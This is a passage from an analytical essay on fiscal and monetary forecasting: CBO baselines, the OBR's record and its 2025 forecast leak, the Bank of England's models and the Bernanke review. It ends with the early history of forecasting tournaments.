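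Republican senators wanted to make the cuts permanent through reconciliation in 2025. They proposed to measure the bill against "current policy", a baseline in which the cuts simply continued and extending them therefore cost nothing. Lindsey Graham, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, said the 1974 act gave him the authority to choose the baseline. At the end of June CBO published estimates on both:

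| Baseline | Effect of the Senate bill on deficits over ten years |
|---|---|
| Current law | About $3.3 trillion higher |
| Current policy | About $0.5 trillion lower |

The bill was the same in both rows. On 30 June the Senate voted 53 to 47, along party lines, to let the current-policy baseline stand. That baseline made the bill look cheaper and left out most of the long-term cost that would have broken the Byrd rule.

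Supporters reasonably argued that a baseline showing a tax increase hardly anyone expects is a poor forecast. Joyce had made the same criticism a year earlier. Supporters also pointed out that CBO already assumes Congress will renew annual spending, and asked why it should treat tax cuts differently.

But Congress had used the other baseline when it passed the cuts. Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year. Congress passes it for eight years, and the score is $800 billion because the cut will expire. Congress then extends the cut for ten years against a current-policy baseline, and the score is zero. The Treasury loses $1.8 trillion over the 18 years, but the scores add up to $800 billion. The 2025 law also included new temporary tax breaks, and their scores were lower because the Senate did count their expiry dates.

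The senators kept CBO as scorekeeper but changed what it measured, which required no pressure on its staff and no change to their methods. CBO went on publishing the current-law figure, which newspapers reported widely. The senators could do this because the budget committees, not CBO, advise on whether a bill breaks the rules. The committees had used that freedom before, in the late 1980s, when they began to base their budgets on the administration's economic forecasts. Congress had set itself fixed deficit targets, and CBO's 1990 profile suggests that the committees did this partly because CBO's gloomier forecasts made the targets harder to reach.

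So protecting a forecaster's staff, budget and methods may not be enough if the people its forecasts constrain can choose which question it answers. But the senators still wanted a number from CBO, and they had to defend their choice of baseline in a public vote.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress treated another of its expert offices, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), very differently. It created OTA in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. In 1989 OTA's budget was $17.9 million, almost the same as CBO's $18.4 million. OTA too was nonpartisan, and a board with equal numbers from each party oversaw it. In July 1994 OTA published *Understanding Estimates of the Impact of Health Reform on the Federal Budget*, a guide to the competing forecasts of what health reform would cost.

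Republicans won control of Congress that November and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress's own staff. They withdrew OTA's funding, and the agency closed in September 1995. Critics said its reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere, and some conservatives thought it was biased.

CBO had faced accusations of bias too, but Congress would have found CBO much harder to close. Joyce cites the political scientist Philip Rocco's analysis of why the office has survived. Persistent deficits kept its work relevant, and the budget committees defended it because it made them more powerful. Members who disliked its estimates found it more useful to seek favourable ones than to abolish the office. OTA had fewer such protections. No bill had to wait for one of its reports and no rule depended on its conclusions, so members could ignore them without consequence.

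Within weeks of OTA's closure, the same Congress let much of the federal government shut down, partly because it insisted that Clinton use CBO's economic forecasts instead of his own.

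## Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), unlike CBO, makes the government's own official forecasts.

Until 2010 the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, made those forecasts, and its minister, the chancellor, had the final say over them. Chancellors had set limits on their own borrowing since 1997. They could keep within a limit by raising taxes or cutting spending, but also by forecasting that borrowing would fall.

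Robert Chote, the OBR's first full-time chair, told the Treasury Committee, the MPs who oversee the Treasury, that the Treasury's deficit forecasts were repeatedly over-optimistic when Gordon Brown was chancellor (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He said its growth forecasts were less of a problem because outsiders could compare them with their own. The optimism was mostly in judgements that few people looked at, such as how much corporation tax financial firms would pay.

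### Optimism in official forecasts

Other governments did the same. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) examined official forecasts in 33 countries and found that they were too optimistic on average, and more so in booms. *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts*, by de Rugy, charts Frankel's figures for the budget balance. On average, forecasts were too favourable by 0.2% of national output one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead.

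Limits on borrowing seem to make this worse. Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of output. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most of those that exceeded the limit kept forecasting, every year until the crisis of 2010, that they would get back below it. In Chile, by contrast, independent panels have estimated the long-run trends behind the budget since 2000, and Frankel reports that official forecasts there have not been too optimistic, even in booms. But Chile is only one country, and its politicians may have been unusually careful to begin with.

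### How the office works

George Osborne created the OBR soon after he became chancellor in 2010, and an Act of 2011 required it to examine and report on whether the public finances are sustainable. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) sets out the main protections. Three people run the forecast, and the chancellor can't appoint or dismiss any of them without the committee's consent. The OBR has a right to any government information it reasonably needs. It must publish five-year forecasts twice a year and assess the accuracy of its earlier forecasts once a year.

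The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2017) gives two reasons for publishing so much detail. Publishing it reassures readers that the forecasts are not "politically motivated wishful thinking", and forecasters who know they will have to justify their judgements make only ones they can defend. Chote also wanted the Treasury to know that his staff would write in detail about any part of the public finances, however dull.

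The chancellor does not have to accept the forecast. Chote told the Treasury Committee that a chancellor could publicly disagree with it and present another view. The OBR can't recommend policies or examine alternative ones.

The OBR is less independent in its resources. In *The OBR*, Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) point out that its budget comes out of the Treasury's allocation and that its Dutch counterpart has about three times the staff. Under Chote, the OBR relied on the equivalent of 125 full-time officials in the tax, welfare and other departments, though it made the final judgements itself.

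Ministers can also influence a forecast by choosing what evidence to send. In 2022 the OBR began to explain more openly how it decided whether a policy would raise growth. Departments then sent so many proposals that Richard Hughes, who had succeeded Chote, said they "overwhelmed" his staff. The OBR credited 19 policies with some effect. It later decided to count only those that would change the economy's potential output by at least 0.1% within five years, and six of the 19 would have qualified. Chote noticed that the papers departments sent were always about benefits. In ten years he never received one in which a department admitted that an earlier policy had worked less well than expected.

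### Its errors

The OBR's most persistent mistake has been overestimating growth in productivity, or output per hour worked. Productivity grew by 2.2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and by 0.5% a year in the decade after. The Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025) says the OBR justified its assumption for future growth as roughly halfway between the two. The OBR kept expecting a recovery that did not come, and in November 2025 it cut its assumption from 1.3% to 1.0%, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). Over five years, that cut lowers the forecast size of the economy by about 1.5%, and forecast tax revenue by a similar proportion if nothing else changes.

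In July 2025 Reuters reported the OBR's finding that its five-year-ahead forecasts had overestimated annual growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Its one-year-ahead forecasts had been too low by 0.4 points, according to MNI's *Net short setting most prominent on Wednesday*. Other British forecasters made similar errors, so political pressure is unlikely to be the cause. An independent forecaster does not need to please the chancellor, but it can still share its profession's belief that growth will return to normal.

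A simple rule would have avoided some of the OBR's errors. The University of Oxford's *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors* (2026) describes a method that averages over the previous two years and so adapts quickly when growth slows. Before the pandemic, this method forecast productivity substantially better than the OBR did. The researchers were testing their own method, but the OBR seems to have had no more skill at forecasting productivity in that period than a fairly simple calculation.

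Borrowing is harder to judge, because errors in spending and revenue can cancel out. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares three forecasts of borrowing in 2024–25, when the government actually borrowed £152 billion:

| Forecast made in | Borrowing forecast | Shortfall in the forecast | Spending above forecast | Revenue above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 (a scenario) | £116bn | £36bn | £216bn | £180bn |
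| March 2023 | £85bn | £66bn | £101bn | £35bn |
| March 2024 | £87bn | £65bn | £64bn | about 0 |

The oldest forecast came closest on borrowing although it was furthest off on both spending and revenue. High inflation had raised both.

About £25 billion of the error in the March 2024 forecast came from later policy changes. *Chart of the week OBR forecast evaluation*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, adds that the Treasury knew of £10 billion of spending pressures and had not told the OBR. The OBR has a legal right to information, but that right is of limited use if the OBR doesn't know what to ask for.

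### Was it better than the Treasury?

Hughes told the Treasury Committee that the OBR had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury for the first three years of a forecast, but less accurate in years four and five. Those later years matter because chancellors' borrowing limits have often applied that far ahead. Hughes said that the OBR had faced a pandemic and an energy crisis, whereas growth in the 2000s was easy to predict. This is a fair point, but it also weakens the good result for the early years. A better test would compare each forecaster with private forecasters of its own time, who faced the same shocks. The OBR has done about as well as the private forecasters of its time.

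Like CBO, the OBR has to assume that the government will do what it says. Governments have repeatedly said they would raise fuel duty with inflation and then not done so, yet the OBR had to include the extra revenue in its main forecast. Plans for spending four and five years ahead are also usually too low, and Hughes said that in recent years this explained all of the error in the OBR's borrowing forecasts for those years. The OBR can now replace departments' plans with a more realistic figure. Hughes welcomed this, while Chote worried that guessing what future ministers will do would draw the office into politics.

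So chancellors lost control of the forecast but could still make it look better by promising future restraint. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) finds the same flaw in the current debt rule, which a government can meet with promises it does not go on to keep.

### September 2022

Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September 2022. On 23 September her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts that would eventually cost about £45 billion a year, on top of large subsidies for energy bills. He published no OBR forecast, although the office had offered to produce one in time. The OBR's *FOI Information on preparatory work for the mini budget* shows that the office had already updated its figures and expected inflation to reach 13.5% in January 2023.

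Investors sold British government bonds, known as gilts. When a gilt's price falls, its yield rises, and the government has to pay more to borrow. The yield on 30-year gilts rose from below 4% to about 5% in four trading days, and the pound fell to a record low against the dollar.

Three causes were at work at once, while interest rates were also rising around the world.

Pension funds made the fall in gilt prices much worse. Many had borrowed against their gilts, so when prices dropped, their lenders demanded more security. The funds sold gilts to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further. On 28 September the Bank of England promised to buy long-dated gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day. The tax cuts were still in place and there was still no forecast, so forced selling, or the fear of it, had probably caused much of the earlier rise in yields.

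The policies mattered too. Jeremy Hunt replaced Kwarteng on 14 October and cancelled most of the tax cuts three days later. Yields fell sharply that day, a month before the OBR published its next forecast.

The effect of the missing forecast is the hardest to isolate. On 26 September Kwarteng promised an OBR forecast for late November, and yields continued to rise. This suggests that a promise alone couldn't calm investors, but it is a poor test because pension funds were already selling. A forecast published with the plans might not have calmed investors either, because it would probably have shown borrowing rising steeply. But without one, lenders had no official estimate of what the plans would cost, and they could reasonably suspect that the chancellor had avoided a forecast he expected to dislike. The omission probably added to the rise in yields, though nobody can say by how much.

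Curtice and colleagues see the episode as strong support for fiscal watchdogs. They also cite studies in which effective borrowing rules, monitored by a watchdog, lower a government's borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. On Britain's debt, that would save £37–55 billion a year. The estimate combines the effects of the rules and the watchdog, and careful governments may be more likely to adopt both, so the OBR's own contribution could be much smaller.

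Even so, lenders had shown that they could make it expensive for a government to ignore a forecaster, even one whose forecasts aren't binding. Kwarteng lost his job after 38 days and Truss resigned the following week. But lenders penalize governments only for ignoring the forecasts that lenders care about. The OBR also publishes a yearly report on long-term risks, with 50-year projections. Hughes said that the government's reply had shrunk from over 100 pages to 10 or 20, and that Parliament didn't debate it.

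The next government passed the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. Before the Treasury announces measures that would cost at least 1% of national output in any year, it must ask the OBR for a forecast. If the Treasury does not ask, the OBR must produce one anyway. Temporary measures in an emergency are exempt. The tax cuts of 2022 were well above the threshold. The Act guarantees a forecast, but a chancellor may still disregard it.

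### The early release of November 2025

On 26 November 2025 the OBR's forecast appeared on its website about half an hour before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was due to deliver her Budget (Markson, *Budget 2025*, 2025). The forecast revealed her main measures. People had downloaded it at least 24,701 times by the time the OBR removed the link (Brown, *Leaked Budget document viewed almost 25,000 times ahead of speech*).

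The inquiry found, the BBC (2025) reported, that journalists had guessed the document's web address, which followed the same pattern as those of earlier forecasts, and that nobody had hacked the site. Two mistakes in setting up the website had left the document unprotected, it found. The inquiry, led by the chair of the OBR's oversight board, called the leak the "worst failure" in the office's history. PoliticsHome's *Budget Leak Was Worst Error In The OBR's History, Says Investigation* quotes its verdict that the error had "inflicted heavy damage on the OBR's reputation". Hughes resigned on 1 December, the day the report came out. Civil Service World's *OBR chair Richard Hughes quits over Budget-document bungle* reports that a minister told Parliament someone had also opened the previous spring's forecast early.

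The early release of the secret document did not make any of the forecast's figures wrong, but anyone could see that it was a lapse, whereas few MPs can judge a productivity forecast. It also mattered for the OBR's real work, because chancellors have to show it their plans before announcing them and need to trust it to keep them secret.

The OBR responded well. It published the inquiry's report within a week, asked the National Cyber Security Centre to investigate further, and published those findings too. But it also gave up some practical independence. It now releases its forecasts through the government's website, and in March 2026 Treasury staff published one on its behalf. A week earlier, the committee's chair had described this arrangement and said it would involve no interference. The Treasury took more than six months to nominate a new chair, and the two remaining members ran the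 office until MPs approved the economist Jonathan Haskel in July 2026.

### Its standing in late 2026

The OBR has kept its role. According to its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), it gave a new chancellor an assessment of the economy and the public finances on 20 July 2026, and he gave it more than the required ten weeks' notice of his Budget. In September the Treasury Committee rejected any fundamental reform of the OBR in *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) and warned ministers against blaming the forecaster for hard choices. The committee also asked for an additional ten-year forecast, so that governments could show the later benefits of investment.

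Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that British budget policy has been worse since 2010 and that the OBR is partly to blame. Each forecast gives the chancellor either spare money or a gap to fill, and which of the two it gives is largely random. Since running costs are hard to cut quickly, governments adjust investment instead, so investment projects constantly stop and start. The pandemic and the energy shocks make his comparison with earlier decades weak, but his point about randomness is sound. *Chancellors' responses to economic news*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, puts the average error in borrowing forecasts over 40 years at 1.8% of national output. If errors of this size follow a bell curve and are as likely to be favourable as unfavourable, a chancellor who is forecast to meet a target by 0.5% of output has only about a 59% chance of meeting it. The true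 chance is probably lower, because borrowing tends to come in near the top of the forecast range.

A change in the law in 2025–26 reduced the problem a little by having the OBR assess the borrowing rules once a year instead of twice. But the OBR's *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (October 2026) again found that the main rule was met by a margin that was small compared with the risks. Chancellors could stop reacting to every revision if they left themselves a larger margin, but they would have to raise taxes or cut spending to get it.

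## The Bank of England's forecasting models

At the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee approve the forecast and decide how to act on it, whereas the OBR makes its forecast for a chancellor to act on. The committee sets Bank Rate, the interest rate that guides what households and firms pay to borrow. Its main job is to keep inflation close to 2% a year. A change in Bank Rate can take a year or two to work through to prices, so the committee has to act on the inflation it expects.

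### From interest rates to prices

*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) describes how the Bank builds its forecast. In 2023, after inflation had risen far above the target, the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

A central bank's main model is a set of equations linking interest rates, spending, jobs, wages and prices. If the committee raises Bank Rate, borrowing costs more, so households and firms spend less. Firms that sell less hire fewer people, workers with fewer job offers settle for smaller pay rises, and firms whose wage bills grow more slowly raise their prices by less. Economists estimate the size of most of these effects from past data. The effects also run the other way. When prices rise faster, for example, workers ask for more pay. A computer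 therefore solves all the equations together, quarter by quarter.

The right decision depends heavily on the estimates. Suppose inflation is heading for 2.6%, and in the model each one-point rise in Bank Rate lowers it by 0.15 points. The committee would have to raise the rate by four points to get inflation down to 2%. If the true effect is twice as large, the same increase would push inflation down to 1.4%.

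Since 2011 the Bank's main model has been COMPASS, which covers 18 economic series. It doesn't model banks in detail, so staff supplement it with other models, and for the first few quarters of the forecast they mostly extrapolate from the latest data. Staff and committee members then adjust the result. In recent years, for instance, members judged that high inflation was raising wages by more, and for longer, than the models implied, so they changed the forecasts of inflation and wages. Each quarter's forecast starts from the previous one, including most of its adjustments.

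The committee also normally assumes that Bank Rate will follow the path implied by financial markets and that the government will do what it has announced, so it can publish a forecast that its own members don't expect to come true. In February 2021, for example, the Bank had to assume that the furlough scheme, under which the government paid the wages of workers with no work to do, would end on schedule, although most people expected an extension. The government extended it shortly afterwards, and unemployment turned out lower than the Bank had forecast.

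### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that a model estimated under one policy may fail when the policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response.

Suppose that workers and firms have long expected inflation of 2%, and that the economy follows this rule:

inflation = expected inflation + 2 × (5% − unemployment).

An economist studying those years would find that unemployment was half a point lower for every extra point of inflation. A government might then accept 5% inflation for good to bring unemployment down from 5% to 3.5%. Unemployment falls at first. But once people expect 5% inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and by the same rule unemployment goes back to 5%. The government is left with higher inflation and no extra jobs. The economist's data were accurate, but they came from a period when people expected 2% inflation.

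Lucas's argument led many economists to build models in which households and firms plan ahead and respond to the policy they expect. COMPASS is one of these models, but it assumes that people's long-run expectations of inflation stay fixed at the 2% target, so inflation in the model always tends to return to it. This assumption described Britain reasonably well while inflation was low, but it meant the model couldn't show what would happen if people stopped believing in the target.

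### Why governments left the decision to central banks

Until 1997 the chancellor set British interest rates, and could be tempted to cut them before an election. The Labour government that took office that May handed this power to the Bank within days. Under this arrangement, called operational independence, the government still chooses the inflation target, but the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee decides how to meet it. The chancellor appoints four of the committee's nine members from outside the Bank. Each member has a vote and has to defend it before Parliament.

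The target also made the Bank's results easy to judge, because anyone can compare the published inflation rate with 2%. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the governor has to explain why in an open letter to the chancellor. The Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026) is a recent example from September.

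Low inflation is better evidence of good policy than of good forecasting. If a central bank does its job well, inflation stays near 2%, and someone who forecasts 2% every time will usually be nearly right.

The Bank was also unusually open about its uncertainty. Aikman and Barwell, in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of economists' replies to Bernanke, date the modern form of its fan chart to February 1996. The chart showed the most likely path of inflation surrounded by shaded bands that widened further into the future. The Bank expected inflation to fall in the central band about 30% of the time and somewhere inside the fan about 90% of the time. Staff based the fan's width on the Bank's past forecast errors, and the committee could tilt it if, for example, they thought inflation was more likely to be above the central path than below it. Over enough years, outsiders could test the Bank's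 calibration by counting how often inflation had landed in each band.

There was also some evidence that central banks forecast better than anyone else. In *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000), Christina and David Romer compared the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts with commercial ones for the years up to 1991. They found that somebody who had both should have put almost no weight on the commercial forecasts. But D'Agostino and Whelan, in *Federal Reserve Information during the Great Moderation* (2008), found that between 1992 and 2001 the Fed kept its advantage only for inflation and only over very short horizons. The advantage may have shrunk partly because inflation had become steadier, which left less for a better forecaster to predict.

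The Federal Reserve keeps its staff forecasts secret for about five years, so they can't have been why the public trusted it at the time. The Bank of England publishes its forecasts immediately, and in the years just before the pandemic its one-year-ahead inflation forecasts were about as accurate as the average outside forecast. The Bank's reputation probably owed more to its independence and to low inflation than to any special skill in forecasting.

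### The inflation the Bank did not forecast

In August 2021 the Bank forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then fall gradually towards 2%. Instead, inflation averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. That error was about 13 times the typical one-year-ahead error of 2015 to 2019.

Other forecasters did about as badly. Bernanke compared the Bank with other central banks and with an average of outside forecasts for Britain. The figures are root-mean-square errors, in percentage points, for inflation one year ahead:

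| Forecaster | 2015–19 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Outside forecasters of British inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |

The countries are not perfectly comparable, since the rise in gas prices hit Europe harder than North America. The last row is a fairer test because the outside forecasters were predicting the same thing as the Bank. Their errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's. By the formula given earlier for combining two weather models, averaging two equally accurate forecasts with that correlation lowers the squared error by only 1.5%, so a minister who distrusted the Bank and asked them for a second opinion would have learned almost nothing new.

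Bernanke concluded there was little basis for singling out the Bank. He attributed the errors mainly to global shocks, but allowed that central banks might also share flaws in their methods. Comparing the banks' errors can't show how much came from each cause, because shared shocks and similar models would both produce similar errors.

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (January 2026), not to be confused with the OBR's report of the same name, tried to separate the causes of the error. Bank staff used a model to recalculate the August 2021 forecast with actual energy prices, which removed about 4 points of the 8.2-point error. The Bank had taken its assumption about gas prices from the markets, and by the third quarter of 2022 gas cost more than four times as much as it had assumed. Prices of other imported goods explained about 3 more points.

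In June 2026 Taylor, a member of the committee, used these results to defend the forecast. He argued in *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026) that the Bank's models would have predicted much of the inflation if the Bank had known what would happen to energy and other global prices. He compared blaming the Bank to marking students' homework with the wrong answer key.

This defence is partly right, since nobody could fairly expect the Bank to predict a war. But staff calculated the effect of energy with a version of COMPASS that they had improved after the crisis, so the calculation doesn't show that the 2021 models would have estimated that effect correctly. And the Bank's usual assumptions would have predicted only about 1 of the 3 points from other foreign prices. The other 2 points reflect an error in the Bank's models, because those prices fed into British inflation faster and more fully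 than the models predicted.

The shocks also don't explain what happened next. The Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts made between August 2021 and August 2023 were too low by an average of nearly 2 percentage points for inflation and nearly 3 for wage growth. Unexpected energy prices account for little of this, and for some of the period energy prices fell by more than the Bank had assumed. Staff think that workers pushed for higher pay to catch up with prices, and that firms then raised prices again. They also suspect that people respond more strongly to inflation once it is high. The Bank's main models can't represent this kind of change in behaviour, which Lucas had warned about.

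### What Bernanke found

Bernanke and his team interviewed about 60 people or small groups, surveyed staff and spent three weeks at the Bank before its November 2023 policy decision. Bernanke sat in on the meetings where staff and committee members argued over the forecast, and on the committee's meetings for that decision.

He praised the staff but thought their tools were in poor condition. The software for retrieving data was so old that finding a series or drawing a chart could take several extra steps. Staff often had to copy results from one model to another by hand. These problems slowed each forecast, which left staff without the time they needed to repair the system.

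COMPASS was still the Bank's main model, but largely in name. Its forecasts tended to bring the economy back to normal, and inflation back to 2%, too quickly. Staff no longer used it to estimate the effects of changing interest rates, which is the main thing a central bank needs a model for. Its most important remaining role was to combine the results of other models and check that the totals were consistent.

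Bernanke also worried about the habit of building each forecast on the last. Small corrections usually make sense, but a long series of them can hide a flaw in the model. If members have to raise the wage forecast every quarter, the wage equation probably needs replacing.

Bernanke made 12 recommendations. He said the Bank should modernise its software, replace COMPASS or at least rebuild it thoroughly, and regularly investigate its forecasting errors. It should give less prominence to its central forecast and publish scenarios alongside it, showing what would happen if, say, energy prices rose further or wages responded more strongly. He also recommended abolishing the fan charts, which he thought had weak foundations and attracted little public attention. He left open whether the committee should publish its own forecast of Bank Rate instead of using the path implied by financial markets.

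On the day the review came out, the Bank promised to act on all 12 recommendations (Bank of England, 2024). That November, the deputy governor for monetary policy presented a plan for doing so in *Managing the present, shaping the future* (Lombardelli, 2024). The trade press called the plan the Bank's largest reform since independence.

### The economists' replies

Many of the economists in Aikman and Barwell's collection were dismayed that the Bank had needed the advice. David Hendry and John Muellbauer asked what the Bank had been thinking if it needed such basic guidance on managing data. Rob Wood, a City economist, wanted Parliament to scrutinise the Bank more closely to stop this happening again.

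Some of them thought the fan charts were no longer useful. But Charles Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, pointed out that the number of possible scenarios is huge and that choosing among them is even more arbitrary than drawing a fan. Aikman said outsiders could check over the years whether inflation fell inside the fan as often as the Bank had said it would, but he couldn't see how anyone would hold the committee to account for a set of scenarios.

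I think Aikman's objection is the more serious one for a body that needs to show its forecasts are reliable.

Bernanke suggested that the Bank publish its record of forecast errors in place of its fan charts. That record shows how wrong the central forecasts were, but it is little help in judging whether the Bank knew how uncertain they were.

Several contributors wanted a more radical change, in which staff would be responsible for the forecast and the committee would respond to it. The present arrangement gives the committee an awkward incentive, because by publishing a forecast of 3% inflation in two years' time it effectively admits that interest rates are on the wrong path. Taylor says the committee sometimes adjusted the forecast substantially to signal where rates should go, when the markets' path for Bank Rate took inflation too far from the target. Such a forecast is partly a message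 to the markets, which makes its errors harder to interpret.

Another economist, whom the editors do not name, doubted that presentation mattered much. This economist thought the committee had misjudged the economy and would have made the same decisions with fan charts, scenarios or any other format.

### What the Bank changed

The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* carries out one of Bernanke's recommendations, and staff published the data and code with it so that outsiders could repeat the tests. Staff had also improved how COMPASS handles energy, built a new model of foreign export prices and begun reviewing the economy's productive capacity more often than once a year. The central forecast is now a staff proposal that a majority of committee members accept as a reasonable baseline, rather than the committee's "best collective judgement".

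Staff also compared the Bank's forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with several alternatives. The table gives each alternative's typical error for inflation divided by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means that the Bank did better:

| Alternative | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from past inflation | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| COMPASS without human adjustments | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
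| Average of outside forecasters | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Bank's summary is that its forecasts were at least as accurate as the alternatives. That is broadly fair, but the first row is less flattering than it sounds. Two and three years ahead, the Bank's whole apparatus of models, meetings and judgement did no better than a formula that looks only at past inflation. In the sense used for weather forecasts, it had no skill at the distances that matter most for setting interest rates. (The second row uses the improved COMPASS of 2025, which had the benefit of hindsight, so it is weak evidence that the human adjustments did harm.)

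A model can still be useful even if it doesn't forecast better than the formula, because the committee can't use the formula to predict what would happen if it raised interest rates. But then the committee is relying on the model's account of cause and effect, which is much harder to check than a forecast of inflation.

The unemployment forecasts are more troubling. An internal evaluation in 2015 found that the Bank tended to forecast too much unemployment, and it went on doing so for the next decade. The furlough scheme explains some of this, but the two-year-ahead forecasts were too high by an average of 0.8 percentage points from 2015 to 2019, before the scheme existed. Bernanke had proposed testing for groupthink at the Bank by asking whether its errors came from unpredictable events or from a persistent failure to correct known problems. The unemployment errors look more like a failure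 to correct a known problem.

### The next energy shock

War in the Middle East drove up energy prices again in 2026. In April the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. According to Taylor, it had last gone without a central forecast in May 2020, when it published a single illustrative scenario instead. In the mildest of the April scenarios, according to Reuters, inflation would peak at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) included a central projection again in July.

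By September inflation had already reached 3.5%, and in November the Bank expected it to rise to about 5% by the middle of 2027 (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Report*, 2026). The mildest scenario now looks much too low. But the Bank never said how likely that scenario was, so nobody can count it as a forecasting error, a difficulty Aikman had foreseen.

The committee seems to have learned from 2022. In November it raised Bank Rate to 4%, although it saw only limited evidence that higher energy prices were spreading to wages and other prices. One of its reasons was that five years of high inflation may have made firms quicker to raise prices and workers quicker to demand more pay. The version of COMPASS that Bernanke reviewed fixed long-run inflation expectations at 2%, so it would have given the committee little reason to worry about that.

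It is harder to say whether the reviews have restored trust. The Bank's continued independence doesn't show that they have, because the law gives the committee its power whether or not anyone believes its forecasts. Sushil Wadhwani, a former committee member, said in the collection of replies that few people outside a "tiny cult" of readers would notice the changes Bernanke had proposed. Those readers can now check the Bank's work more easily, and the Bank has fixed some of the faults Bernanke found. But the reviews have so far done more to describe the Bank's errors than to end them. Taylor, who thinks interest rates were too high, reports that the forecasts made during 2025 erred repeatedly in one direction, this time by predicting too much inflation. The two-year-ahead forecasts made during the present shock will be a better test, but their accuracy won't be known until 2028.

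## Forecasting tournaments, first for people and then for AI

The Bank of England appoints its forecasters before measuring their accuracy, whereas the organisers of a forecasting tournament measure accuracy first. They ask every entrant the same questions, score the answers once the outcomes are known, and only then decide whose judgement to rely on.

Tournaments grew out of doubts about experts. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock then collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that crude extrapolation from past trends had been more accurate. The experts therefore had no skill by the standard used for weather forecasts.

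### The intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015

American intelligence agencies had their own reason to test forecasters after wrongly concluding in 2002 that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. In September 2011 their research agency, IARPA, began a four-year tournament, which Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe in *Superforecasting* (2015). Every morning, each of five research teams had to submit a probability for every open question, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a given date. Most of the nearly 500 questions had an answer within a year. IARPA graded the forecasts using the Brier score and compared each team with the simple average of a control group's forecasts.

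Tetlock ran one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. About 2,800 volunteers took part in the first year. The project randomly assigned them to work alone or in online teams, and gave some of them a short course in probability. The course improved accuracy by about 10%, and teams were 23% more accurate than individuals. Because the assignment was random, these gains probably came from the course and the teamwork rather than from differences between the people.

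After the first year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its 2,800 volunteers, 58 people, into teams together and called them superforecasters. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, while luck alone would have kept only about one in fifty there. Working together probably also helped them stay there. By the end of the tournament, they had outperformed the other volunteers by more than 60%.

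The project's combined forecasts beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and IARPA then dropped the other four teams. Part of the margin came from how the project combined forecasts. It averaged them, giving more weight to people with good records, and then moved the average closer to 0 or 100%. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before considering the evidence, and two people with entirely separate evidence each put it at 70%. Someone with all the evidence would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and get about 84%. A plain average stays at 70% and loses some of the information in the two forecasts. Real forecasters share much of their evidence, so the project had to learn from past questions how far to move the average.

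In 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that superforecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. This became the tournament's most famous result, but it is weaker than it sounds because some of the gap may come from how each side combined its forecasts. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, where staff traded on the outcomes of events, while Good Judgment used a different method.

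### Why governments made little use of superforecasters

Tetlock and his colleagues founded a company, also called Good Judgment, to sell superforecasters' work, and it has some government clients. But no large government has given superforecasters a regular role in its decisions.

One reason is that a senior analyst may lose a tournament to a stranger working from home, and everyone can see the scores. Ministers face a similar risk, because a published forecast that gives a newly announced policy a 20% chance of success will mostly help the opposition.

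The questions were also narrow. A tournament can score "Will the two governments sign a ceasefire before 1 July?" but not "What should we do if the talks fail?", and officials mostly face the second kind. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that decision makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome. They also need to know why it is likely and what would change it. At the Harvard conference in June 2026, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock advises, suggested that researchers start from questions policymakers care about instead of the academic literature (Harvard Kennedy School).

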